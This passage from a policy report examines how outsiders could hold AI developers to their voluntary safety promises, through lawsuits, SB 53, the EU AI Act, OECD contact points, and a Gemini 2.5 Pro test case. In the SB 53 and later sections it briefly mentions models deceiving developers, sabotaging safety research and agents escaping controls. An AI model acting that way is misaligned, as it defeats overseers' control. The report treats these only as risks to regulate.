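State attorneys general can also bring cases over misleading claims. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Eight states filed another consumer protection suit in October. In November, California accused the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

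Members of the public can help start or support such cases. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the state asks anyone with information about OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents, or similar ones, to use its online reporting page. The attorney general then decides how to proceed.

Outsiders keep control of a complaint only if they sue. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (formerly xAI) in San Francisco. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The groups want to block the companies from developing AI models, according to CBS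 News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*.

A court has to rule on the groups' claims unless they settle or withdraw. But private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property because of the practice. That will be difficult for campaign groups whose main concern is a catastrophe that has not happened.

#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making companies' own promises enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and prohibits misleading statements about compliance. A company may change its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

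The first public test came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this rating should have triggered safeguards against a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. If so, OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore the law.

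Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company responded that it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests had found no such autonomy in the new model. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model.

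The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project has the better argument on timing. A promise hardly limits a release if the company can decide what the promise means in the same document that announces the release. Without OpenAI's test results, outsiders cannot judge whether the safeguards were necessary.

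The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it meant the Midas Project could not learn whether anyone was considering its allegation.

SB 53 also requires California's Office of Emergency Services to provide a way for developers and the public to report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and deception by a model counts if it subverts the developer's controls and materially increases catastrophic risk. The access to the Medicare portal caused no physical injury, so it would probably not qualify unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI in this way.

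Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, and the company may not punish them for it. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation. These provisions do not protect an engineer whose work does not involve these risks, although California's general whistleblower law may.

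Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois requires safety audits. The firm also mentions a bill before Congress, the FRONTIER Act, which would cover risk management and independent evaluation.

#### The EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, a company that builds a product on someone else's general-purpose model (a "downstream provider") can complain to the AI Office that the model's provider has broken the rules. The complaint must give reasons and identify the provisions concerned. A start-up that sells a medical chatbot based on OpenAI's model could use this route, but a patient who used the chatbot could not.

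A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission can then use its powers to demand information or examine the model. Outsiders could try to persuade the panel to raise an alert, but the panel has no duty to reply.

Employees and others with a professional relationship to a model provider can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025. They can report anonymously in any official EU language and receive progress updates. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

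Anyone may complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products on sale are legal. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision. This route also suits complaints about finished AI systems, such as recruitment software, better than complaints about how a developer tested the underlying model, because overseeing that testing is mainly the AI Office's job.

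### Promises that none of these routes covers

Signatories that never published a safety framework have broken the Seoul commitments, but that is not in itself illegal. SB 53 would require a framework only from signatories large enough to fall under it, and the EU only from those that offer the most capable models in Europe. British politicians used an open letter in 2025 to accuse Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

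The White House accord is similar. If a company advertised an audit that never took place, it might be deceiving consumers, and the FTC could then act. If it appointed no auditor, or gave the auditor too little access to do the job, it would have broken its commitment to the president but not necessarily any law.

SB 53's frameworks concern catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The law therefore doesn't cover promises about lesser harms, such as a developer's promise to test whether its model gives users bad medical advice. European law might apply to a breach of such a promise, but only if the developer also broke a duty under the AI Act, and the FTC might act only if the breach misled consumers.

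A pledge is even harder to enforce once a company has withdrawn it. Anthropic's promise to pause was not deceptive merely because the company later withdrew it, and SB 53 requires companies to explain such changes but does not prevent them.

Outsiders cannot report a breach of a promise they have not seen. In August 2026, the federal government completed a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework. If a developer agrees to a review under it and then withholds a model, the government and the developer's staff may be the only ones who know.

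## How an AI safety promise would fare under the complaint procedure

The British politicians who accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises had no office to complain to, so they signed an open letter. Their accusation is a good test case for the complaint procedure because it is specific and most of the facts are public.

The test assumes that governments had let NCPs hear complaints under the Seoul commitments, with the same steps and powers as under the Guidelines. This assumption is needed because breaking a Seoul commitment is not in itself a breach of the Guidelines. Anyone complaining to an NCP today would have to allege something the Guidelines do cover, for example that Google had misled consumers about its safety testing.

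### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. The dates below come from TIME and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the letter.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "experimental". Within days, all free users of Gemini have it |
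| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no model card because the release is experimental, but that Google has run safety tests |
| 9 April | Google does not answer a journalist who asks whether the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, took part |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card that does not mention outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document that mentions outside testers but names none |
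| Late June | Google appears to publish a longer report |
| 29 August | PauseAI UK publishes the letter |

PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to the head of Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, lists 63 signatories, though press reports gave 60. Many of the signatories sit in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The letter relies mainly on paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, under which companies explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models. In its background paper, PauseAI calls Google's silence an explicit breach of that paragraph and also alleges a breach of the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment.

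Google denied breaking any promise. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*. It told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that AISI received the model only after the release.

### London or Washington

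The US NCP could claim the lead because Google has its headquarters in California, but it makes no determinations. The complainants would do better to file in London, because the UK NCP does make determinations and, as the recipient of the complaint, would have the final say on which NCP leads. It could point out that Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group picked Google over other developers with similar lapses for the same reason.

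Google could reply that it signed the commitments itself and that its London laboratory did not. The UK NCP would probably still take the case, but it would be in an awkward position. It belongs to the trade department, and TIME notes that the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI to align itself with the Trump administration.

### Is the promise precise enough to break?

At the initial assessment, the NCP would have to decide whether each allegation was material and substantiated. The Seoul text sets out what companies will do, but its only firm deadline is for publishing a safety framework.

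The allegation that the model card came too late is weaker than it looks, because companies promised to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable uses without setting a deadline, and Google published its card after 22 days. Google's 2023 commitments to the White House would have been a better basis for the allegation. As Fortune (2025) pointed out, the company had pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the current state of the art.

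Paragraph I does set a deadline, since companies must assess risks before deploying a model, but Google says it did so. Companies need to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators and "home governments". The UK government's text defines a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Google is the United States. Google could therefore keep the model from the British institute until after the release without clearly breaking the paragraph. An NCP would probably reject this claim unless the complainants had evidence that Google had skipped its own tests.

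The claim under paragraph VIII is the strongest. For five months Google did not say publicly which outsiders had tested the model, even when a journalist asked. Google would have a defence, because the paragraph doesn't specify whether companies owe this explanation for each model or only for their general process. But companies assess risks model by model, and the public would learn very little about any one model from a general description. The allegation is credible enough to pass an initial assessment.

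NCPs have some experience of interpreting vague wording. In the Bonsucro case, the UK NCP decided that membership fees created a business relationship. It could likewise interpret "deploying", which the Seoul text does not define. Google treated an experimental release as short of deployment, although it had given hundreds of millions of people access to the model. In a later model card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, Google renamed the version it had called "Preview" as "Experimental (03-25)", which suggests that the model it documented in April was the one it had released in March. An NCP could easily find that a model is deployed once anyone can use it, and every other signatory would then know what to expect.

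This works only where the text contains a word to interpret. An NCP that ruled that 22 days was too long would be adding a deadline that no company had accepted. Nobody could correct an NCP that misread the text, either. The OECD's Investment Committee can clarify the Guidelines, but the Seoul commitments have no equivalent body, so the British and French NCPs could define "deployment" differently and both definitions would stand.

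Choosing the right version of the promise would be easier. The UK government records only one update to its page between May 2024 and the release, which added companies, so the original wording applied. That wording lets companies' approaches "evolve" if they publish the change and their reasons. Google might argue that it made such a change in April, when it told Fortune that it would issue a fuller safety report "once per model family". But that was after the release, and NCPs judge conduct by the standard that applied at the time.

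A more serious obstacle is that Google had already done much of what the complainants wanted. The UK NCP rejected allegations against British Airways over wording that the airline had withdrawn before the complaint arrived. By the same reasoning, it could reject most of a complaint filed in August about documents that Google had published by June. Because a company can end this kind of breach by complying late, complainants would have to file within days of a release or show that the company was repeatedly late.

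### Who complains when nobody has been hurt

Nobody claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro had injured them. PauseAI wrote in *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) that today's models "aren't dangerous enough to cause mass destruction", but it wanted developers to get used to rigorous testing before their models became dangerous.

This should not stop the complaint. An NCP asks whether the complainant has an interest in the matter, and under the OECD's Procedures it offers help to "other interested parties" as well as to businesses, unions and NGOs. The two members of the French parliament who complained about Shein had not been harmed by its clothes. British legislators have at least as good a claim to an interest in AI testing, since without binding rules they depend largely on what companies choose to publish.

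Google might object that PauseAI's real aim is to halt the development of advanced AI, which PauseAI says openly. Bonsucro similarly objected that the complainants were using it to reach somebody else, but the UK NCP accepted the complaint.

The lack of a victim causes another problem if the parties reach an agreement. A union settling with an employer can ask its members whether the terms are good enough. PauseAI UK cannot consult the people a dangerous model might one day harm, who could live anywhere. If it accepted weak terms, nobody could say whether those people would have agreed.

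### What there would be to mediate

The letter makes three demands of Google:

1. define deployment so that it includes any model the public can use;
2. publish a timetable for the safety reports on all future models; and
3. name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they tested it.

These would suit mediation well. None would cost Google much compared with developing a model, and each leaves room for compromise. For example, Google might not want to reveal when outsiders were testing an unreleased model, because competitors could guess the release date, but it could offer to publish the testing dates after the release.

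It also wouldn't matter that nobody received compensation, because the Guidelines recognise a changed practice as a form of remedy. The agreement between Lombard Odier and the IUF paid nobody either. An agreement with Google would be easier to check than many that NCPs have arranged. If Google promised to publish a model card on the day of release, anyone could see whether it had done so, and the NCP could follow up with very little effort.

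The confidentiality rules fit this dispute badly, however. If Google had first named its testers in mediation, PauseAI UK could not have told the public without Google's consent, even though its complaint was about a lack of public information. TIME got the names and published them, so the group would have done better to ask TIME. An NCP that hears complaints about transparency should therefore settle at the start what the parties may publish.

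Google might also have refused to take part. The UK NCP could still have examined the complaint and determined whether Google had met paragraph VIII, using little more than Google's published documents.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

The evidence for the claim under paragraph VIII consists of names and dates, which are harmless to disclose. A complaint that Google had not properly tested the model would be much harder to decide, because the company holds the test results and the NCP cannot demand them. Disclosing some of the results could also help criminals. In the document it added in April, Google concluded that the model had made "significant" though not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and hackers could use a detailed account of what the model can hack.

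Paragraph VII allows companies to withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should then share it with "trusted actors", such as their home government. The commitments don't specify which information should be public and which should go only to trusted actors. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers where to draw this line before training begins.

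*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers tell only governments how they build and train a model. They would share test results, incidents and safeguards more widely, with other participating developers and vetted independent experts. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors were also based, so support for the idea is not limited to the companies' critics.

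An NCP could borrow part of this. Under the Procedures, it may keep sensitive information from the other side on reasonable request, and may seek advice from public authorities and experts. The UK NCP could ask AISI to read Google's results and report only whether the company had run the tests it claimed, and when. The complainants would have to trust AISI's answer without seeing the documents. That would be less fair to them, and the Norwegian NCP refused to accept this unfairness in the Telenor case. But otherwise the NCP may have to decide without the most important evidence.

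AISI would not be an ideal adviser, because the dispute is partly about its own late access to the model. It also relies on developers to give it models voluntarily, so it may be reluctant to help an NCP criticise one. Most other countries would have even more trouble finding an adviser. Kolt and colleagues want the government bodies that receive such information to have secure systems, technical skill, the authority to act and independence. An NCP with one part-time official is unlikely to have secure systems or technical skill.

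Companies also have a legal reason to withhold information. Kolt and colleagues warn that disclosing safety information can increase a developer's liability, and that a duty to disclose test results may discourage thorough testing. They suggest that regulation could protect developers from liability arising from what they report. An NCP cannot offer that protection. Telenor's former customers filed a class action four months after the Norwegian NCP criticised the company.

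The Norwegian NCP counted missing evidence against Telenor. Doing the same for safety tests would work poorly, because it could push a careful developer to reveal something dangerous. Existing NCP practice is good enough for promises to publish something, but not for promises about what a company does in private.

### Complaints take longer than new models

If a complaint had been filed on the day of the letter and taken the average 29 months, it would end in January 2028. Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, about eight months after Gemini 2.5 Pro. Around then, an NCP that met its three-month target for the initial assessment would have been deciding whether to accept the complaint. Even the relatively quick Lombard Odier case took longer than the gap between the two models.

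In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a much faster check, a US-led watchdog to which developers would give their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). An NCP is allowed three times as long just to decide whether a complaint deserves examination.

A small group that files a complaint may shut down before the complaint is resolved. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, a review by the group's organiser, its funding was due to run out in mid-2026, and it was looking for more.

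The best reply is that a complaint can be about a practice instead of a single model. Google decides whether to publish a safety report each time it releases a model, so a recommendation made in 2028 could still be useful. The Dutch NCP's findings on how Uber deactivates drivers likewise did not depend on which version of the software Uber was using. This approach does not work if the company has changed the practice or rewritten the promise in the meantime, or if the complainants want to stop a particular release.

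The open letter may have worked faster than an NCP could have. According to the review of PauseAI UK's year, Google gave AISI access to Gemini 3 Pro before its release, a couple of months after the letter. The review does not show that the letter was the reason, and Google may have planned this anyway.

The letter could not settle whether Google had broken its promise. PauseAI says it had, Google denies it, and no independent body has given a reasoned answer. Such an answer would also have helped other developers. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after release, the same delay as Google's, and xAI had published none for Grok 4 at the time of the letter. An NCP's decision on what paragraph VIII requires would have applied to all these developers, even if it came late.

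### Harms, broken promises and future risks

The procedure is better suited to complaints about past harm than its record suggests. If an AI system wrongly rejects job applicants or exposes patients' files, the people affected can say what happened to them and what would put it right. The company can offer a fresh decision, an apology or compensation, as Heineken did for its former workers. Delay is bad for these complainants, but a payment is still worth having after two years. The main difficulty is proving what the system did, because the company holds the logs.

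The complaint procedure should work well if the company promised something publicly visible, such as publishing a report or naming its testers. An NCP could decide such a case mostly from public documents, and might need weeks rather than years if the promise was clearly worded and the NCP did not have to wait for mediation. The procedure would work badly for a promise not to deploy a model above the company's own risk threshold, because the NCP would see only the tests that the company chose to show it.

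The procedure is least suited to a risk that has not yet led to harm. Complaints about such risks are allowed in principle, since due diligence covers potential harm and people can complain about a planned project. But a planned mine has a known site and neighbours who can describe what they stand to lose, and work on it is often years away. With a new AI model, anyone could be at risk, the evidence may be too dangerous to share, and the release may be weeks away. An NCP cannot order the company to wait, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to compensate or no adequate sum.

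A complaint about a future risk is more promising if it concerns a lasting weakness, such as a developer's failure to plan for an agent that escapes its controls. But the Norwegian NCP criticised Telenor's lack of planning only after the coup had made clear what the company should have prepared for. None of the cases described here includes such a finding against a technology company before something had gone wrong.

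## Who could run a complaint channel for AI commitments, and with what powers

The Gemini example depends on governments letting NCPs hear complaints about the Seoul commitments. Other bodies could hear them instead, and some would have better access to evidence or more power over the company. The table compares five options. The last, a channel that companies write into their own agreement, has two rows because it could lead to either a panel's ruling or binding arbitration.

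| Host | Closest precedent | Evidence it could see | Independence | Likely consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCPs with added AI expertise | 25 years of NCP complaints | Whatever the parties hand over | Varies by country; many are in trade ministries | A public statement, in some countries with a determination |
| The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework | The UN Global Compact's dialogue procedure | Published answers and the company's reply | Answers to governments | A public note that somebody disputes the answer |
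| Government AI security institutes | Testing agreements with developers | Unreleased models, if the developer agrees | Depends on one government and on developers' goodwill | Advice, or a published finding |
| An independent panel | The World Bank Inspection Panel | The institution's records and staff | Strong during the investigation, weaker afterwards | A plan to put things right, if the board agrees |
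| A company-funded panel | Meta's Oversight Board | Whatever the company agrees to answer | Outside members, company money | Binding rulings on single cases, advice on the rest |
| Binding arbitration | The Bangladesh Accord | Whatever the arbitrators order the parties to produce | Arbitrators whom neither side controls | An award that courts can enforce |

### Contact points with technical help

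NCPs could start soonest because they already have a complaint procedure and offices in 52 countries. A single government could probably tell its own NCP to hear complaints about the Seoul commitments, whereas all adhering governments would have to agree to change the OECD's Procedures.

NCPs would need technical help. The OECD reports that several already struggle to get access to expertise. A small group of engineers at the OECD, whom any NCP could consult, would cost far less than 52 separate hires. It would also make the British and French NCPs more likely to interpret the same commitment in the same way. But it would not give an NCP the power to demand documents, nor would it change the US NCP's policy against determinations.

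### Challenging answers to the OECD's questionnaire

The OECD could instead let readers dispute what companies write in its Hiroshima questionnaire. It would forward each dispute to the company, set a deadline and publish the reply beside the original answer. The UN Global Compact, a scheme in which companies report on how they observe ten principles, works somewhat like this. It passes serious allegations on to the company and can publicly list a company that refuses to discuss them. It has also removed thousands of companies that stopped reporting.

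Letting readers challenge companies' answers to the OECD questionnaire would be cheap, and it would suit claims that readers can check themselves. If a company wrote that it publishes a safety report for every major model, a reader could point to a model without one. For anything that happens inside the company, the OECD would have to rely on the company's own account. A developer that disliked the challenges could also stop filling in the questionnaire, because participation is voluntary.

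### AI security institutes

Britain's AISI and its American counterpart have the staff and secure systems that NCPs lack. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before release.

This access depends on developers' consent. A developer that expected the institute to rule against it might stop sharing models, and the institute would then lose its main work over a few complaints. The British institute has also said from the start that it is not a regulator. It would be better suited to giving a complaint body expert advice than to handling complaints itself.

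A government could reduce the conflict by law. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents, can compel people to give evidence, and makes non-binding recommendations. American law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which gives airlines less reason to hide what went wrong. An AI institute with the same powers and legal protection could establish the facts of an incident and leave another body to decide whether the developer had broken a commitment. The protection would also address the fear of liability that makes developers reluctant to disclose test results.

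### An independent panel: the World Bank's experience

The World Bank finances roads, dams and other public projects, and has written rules for itself on matters such as the treatment of people who lose their homes. Its Inspection Panel investigates complaints that the Bank has broken those rules. The Inspection Panel is a close match for a panel on AI commitments, which would also hold developers to standards they had chosen themselves.

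The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, according to the Panel's *Mandate and Procedures*. The Panel's three members cannot have worked for the Bank in the two years before they join and can never work for it again after their five-year term, according to Accountability Console's *WB Inspection Panel*. Few AI evaluators could meet an equivalent rule today, since many move between developers, institutes and non-profits.

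The Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries by May 2026, according to Daniel Bradlow and David Hunter, two law professors who helped set up the Panel, in IPS's *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026). That is about six complaints a year, and most do not lead to an investigation. At its 25th anniversary, the Panel had received 128 complaints and was working on its 36th investigation, according to an opinion article on Devex.

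The results have been mixed. Bradlow and Hunter count among the successes a case about a road in Uganda that put women and children at risk. In Bolivia, the Panel found that harm from another road stemmed from management's failure to follow its own policies, but the communities say they have had no redress, according to Bank Information Center's *The World Bank Group has a rare chance to fix its accountability*. The same campaign group criticises the Panel for declining to investigate a census project in Ecuador that it says caused Indigenous and Afro-Ecuadorian people to lose their social benefits.

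A Task Force appointed by the Bank's boards reviewed the Panel and its sister bodies in its *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). It thought the Panel's investigations were highly professional and found that many had led management to act. It also listed limits on the Panel's mandate: the Panel needs the board's approval to investigate, cannot recommend how to fix the problems it finds, and can check whether management has carried out its plan only under certain conditions.

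A sister body, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), has a stronger mandate. It handles complaints about the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies. The CAO can start investigations without the board's approval, make recommendations and monitor what follows. It also mediates disputes. In a survey covering 23 of these cases, IFC clients and community members both rated the process and its outcome at about seven or eight out of ten, while NGOs gave somewhat lower scores.

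#### When the board overruled its watchdog

In June 2026 the CAO lost a dispute about what the IFC's rules cover. It had received a complaint in 2022 on behalf of 18 Cambodians who had borrowed from small-loan companies financed by the IFC. In a 142-page report, the CAO found extensive harm and concluded that the IFC had not complied with its own sustainability policy, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). ICIJ (2026), a consortium of investigative journalists, saw an earlier draft and reported that it described the problems with the lenders in far more detail.

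The IFC's management replied that the policy does not apply to microfinance, so the case lay outside the CAO's remit. The board agreed, saying in a statement published by the IFC (2026) that there had been "no policy noncompliance", and approved management's own plan. The plan, which the CAO will monitor, offers the 18 borrowers a facilitator to help with matters such as restructuring their loans.

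Janine Ferretti resigned as head of the CAO the day after the board's statement (Ferretti, 2026, *Announcement of Resignation of CAO Director General, Janine Ferretti*). In July the board told the CAO to suspend its other cases on consumer protection in microfinance and to take no new ones until the board had discussed the policy (CAO, 2026). Two advocates for affected communities call the overruling unprecedented (TriplePundit, 2026, *At the World Bank, “Efficiency” is Code for “Weak Accountability”*).

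The borrowers may still get more from this than most NCP complainants do. But the decision matters for AI because a developer could use the same defence and dispute what its promise covers. Google said that an experimental release did not need a model card yet, and OpenAI said that its safeguards applied only to a model with two dangerous abilities at once. A panel on AI promises would need the power to make the final decision on what a promise covers. Otherwise, companies would win cases by redefining their promises after a complaint.

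The World Bank's latest reform does not solve this problem. On 8 June the boards agreed to merge the Panel, its dispute resolution service and the CAO into one mechanism that reports to them and is independent of management, according to the World Bank Group (2026). In Cambodia's case, though, the board overruled the watchdog. CAO's *Announcement of Recruitment Process* (2026) confirms that the boards will appoint a single head of the new mechanism. Bradlow and Hunter had argued for keeping three panel members to judge compliance, because one person finds it harder to withstand pressure.

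### A company-funded panel: Meta's Oversight Board

Meta created the Oversight Board, an outside panel for disputes about posts on Facebook and Instagram, which began taking cases in October 2020. Meta put $130 million into a trust to fund the board and in 2022 promised another $150 million, which makes it harder for the company to punish an unwelcome ruling by cutting the budget.

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. It must answer the Board's wider recommendations but can reject them. In 2021 the Board published 20 decisions and overturned Meta in 14 of them, so it was willing to rule against the company that paid for it. But users had submitted more than a million appeals by the end of that year, so nearly everyone who appealed got no decision.

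The Oversight Board's access to evidence depended on Meta. When the Board reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions. The company declined to answer seven and answered two only in part. The Board upheld the suspension but said that Facebook could not leave it indefinite. Facebook then set it at two years.

Meta also kept control of its rules. In January 2025 it loosened its policy on hateful speech and said it would end fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States. In April the Board said Meta had announced the changes hastily and had published nothing about any human rights checks it made beforehand.

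A panel like Meta's Oversight Board could rule on whether an AI developer had published a report on time, and the developer would probably obey, because publishing a report is a small burden. Meta's compliance with rulings on single posts is much weaker evidence that a developer would obey a ruling to withdraw a model that earns it billions. The panel also couldn't stop the developer from deleting the commitment.

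### Binding arbitration: the Bangladesh Accord

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh, which housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Clothing brands then signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI. More than 200 brands eventually joined. They agreed to have their suppliers independently inspected, ensure that the suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from factories that refused to make them.

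The Accord let the unions take a brand to binding arbitration, and courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards under a 1958 treaty. The unions filed two cases in 2016, alleging that two brands had not made their suppliers fix hazards in time. Both brands settled by January 2018, before the arbitrators ruled on the substance. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The procedure kept the brands' names confidential.

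These cases took less than two years, compared with an average of 29 months for an NCP case, and produced money for a specific purpose. By 2019 the Accord reported that factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Arbitration was probably only part of the reason, because factories also risked losing their customers and the Accord published the inspection reports.

Copying this for AI would be difficult. The unions could bring a claim because they had signed the Accord and represented the workers in danger. People at risk from AI models have no such organisation, so developers would have to sign with somebody else, such as consumer associations or governments. Developers would also have to rewrite their promises so that breaches could be identified. An engineer can check whether a factory has a fire door, but an arbitrator would struggle to decide whether a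 developer had broken a promise to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

### Proposals for AI channels since 2024

Most published proposals would get information out of developers and leave it to others to decide what to do with it.

- **Reporting to governments and experts.** Kolt and colleagues would have developers report near misses as well as actual harm. Only developers that contribute reports would receive safety information from the others, which rewards joining. Independent experts would advise governments on what information to ask for.
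- **Warnings from staff.** In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation. They did not specify who would run that organisation or what it would have to do with a report.
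- **Protection for whistleblowers.** The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that US senators introduced in May 2025, would let employees complain to the Department of Labor if their company punished them for reporting an AI danger or a breach of the law.
- **Flaw reports.** Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, propose a standard form on which outside researchers report flaws in AI systems, along with legal protection for researchers who act in good faith. A shared centre would pass on reports of flaws that affect several developers' models.

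A complaint body could use all four of these. A flaw report is dated evidence that the developer knew of a problem, and a protected employee could say whether a promised test took place. But none of them would give an outsider a reasoned decision on whether a company had kept its promise.

### Embedded evaluators as witnesses

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

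Such evaluators could fill the largest gap in the procedure, which is the lack of independent evidence about a developer's tests. An evaluator who had been on site could say whether a promised test took place, when, and whether the developer released the model despite a bad result. They could do this without revealing anything dangerous about the model.

Evaluators could testify to a complaint body only if their contracts let them answer its questions. If the developer could veto an answer or end the contract afterwards, the complaint body would learn little from them. A duty to testify may also make the developer's staff speak less freely to evaluators, who might become witnesses against their employer. Limiting the duty to a few factual questions would reduce that problem.

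Only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have made these pledges, which are themselves voluntary. If either company gave its evaluators office space but no access to the important tests, outsiders would again have nowhere to complain.

### What the rules would have to settle

Anyone should be able to complain about a missing document, because who complains does not affect whether the document exists. Complaints about internal tests are more likely to succeed if they come from employees, who would need anonymity. People also have to know that the channel exists. The Task Force found that the World Bank does not require borrowers to tell affected communities about the Panel, and that people generally have difficulty finding out about it. A developer could solve this by linking to the channel on every model card.

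The rules should also say which body handles a complaint when more than one could. Three complaint mechanisms jointly handled a dispute over the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, each under its own policy, and the Task Force noted how much effort the co-ordination took. A complaint about a medical chatbot built on another company's model could easily require similar co-ordination.

AI companies could agree in advance to answer the complaint body's factual questions and to show sensitive test results to security-cleared experts. The experts would tell both sides only whether the results supported the company's account. If a company refused even this, the body could fairly decide against it. This arrangement would avoid the choice the Norwegian NCP faced in the Telenor case, between relying on documents the complainants could not see and deciding without them.

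**Deadlines.** A body could decide within 30 days whether a company has published a promised report. Meta's Oversight Board has a procedure for urgent cases, and in December 2023 it decided the first two, on posts about the Israel–Hamas war, within 12 days of accepting them. Mediation needs longer, but it also needs a limit. The World Bank's dispute resolution service allows 12 months, extendable to 18, and a case without an agreement then goes to investigation. In the two cases that the Task Force studied in detail, the deadline helped the parties to agree but left some issues for later negotiation. Standard terms for mediation, which NCPs discussed in 2025, would also save time, because parties can fail to agree on terms, as Uber and its drivers did.

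A complaint channel for AI commitments should determine whether companies have kept them. The commitments are new and loosely worded, and a confidential settlement would not show the public what a term like "deploy" means. A new body could put mediation and investigation under separate heads from the start, as Bradlow and Hunter wanted the World Bank to do. This would make it easier to answer the objection that a mediator cannot also be a judge than it is in an NCP with one official.

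If the panel finds that a company broke a commitment, the company should at least have to correct the breach or explain publicly, by a fixed date, why it will not. The panel could also send its decision to regulators and to the auditor and board committee that the White House accord requires. A company that still claims to keep the commitment after such a finding may be deceiving consumers, and the FTC or a state attorney general could then act with powers the panel lacks. The agreement should also cover breaches from before a company withdrew. The CAO has found that some of its hardest cases are those in which the IFC had already sold its investment and had little influence left.

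**Who pays.** The CAO has a budget of $15.15 million for the 2026 financial year, 43 staff and 46 open cases, 18 of which it is only monitoring. The Inspection Panel has $5.36 million and ten open cases. All 52 NCPs together have 93 staff. If the six companies that signed the White House accord split a budget the size of the CAO's, each would pay about $2.5 million a year, which any of them could easily afford. They should pay it into a trust several years in advance, so that no company could threaten the budget during a case.

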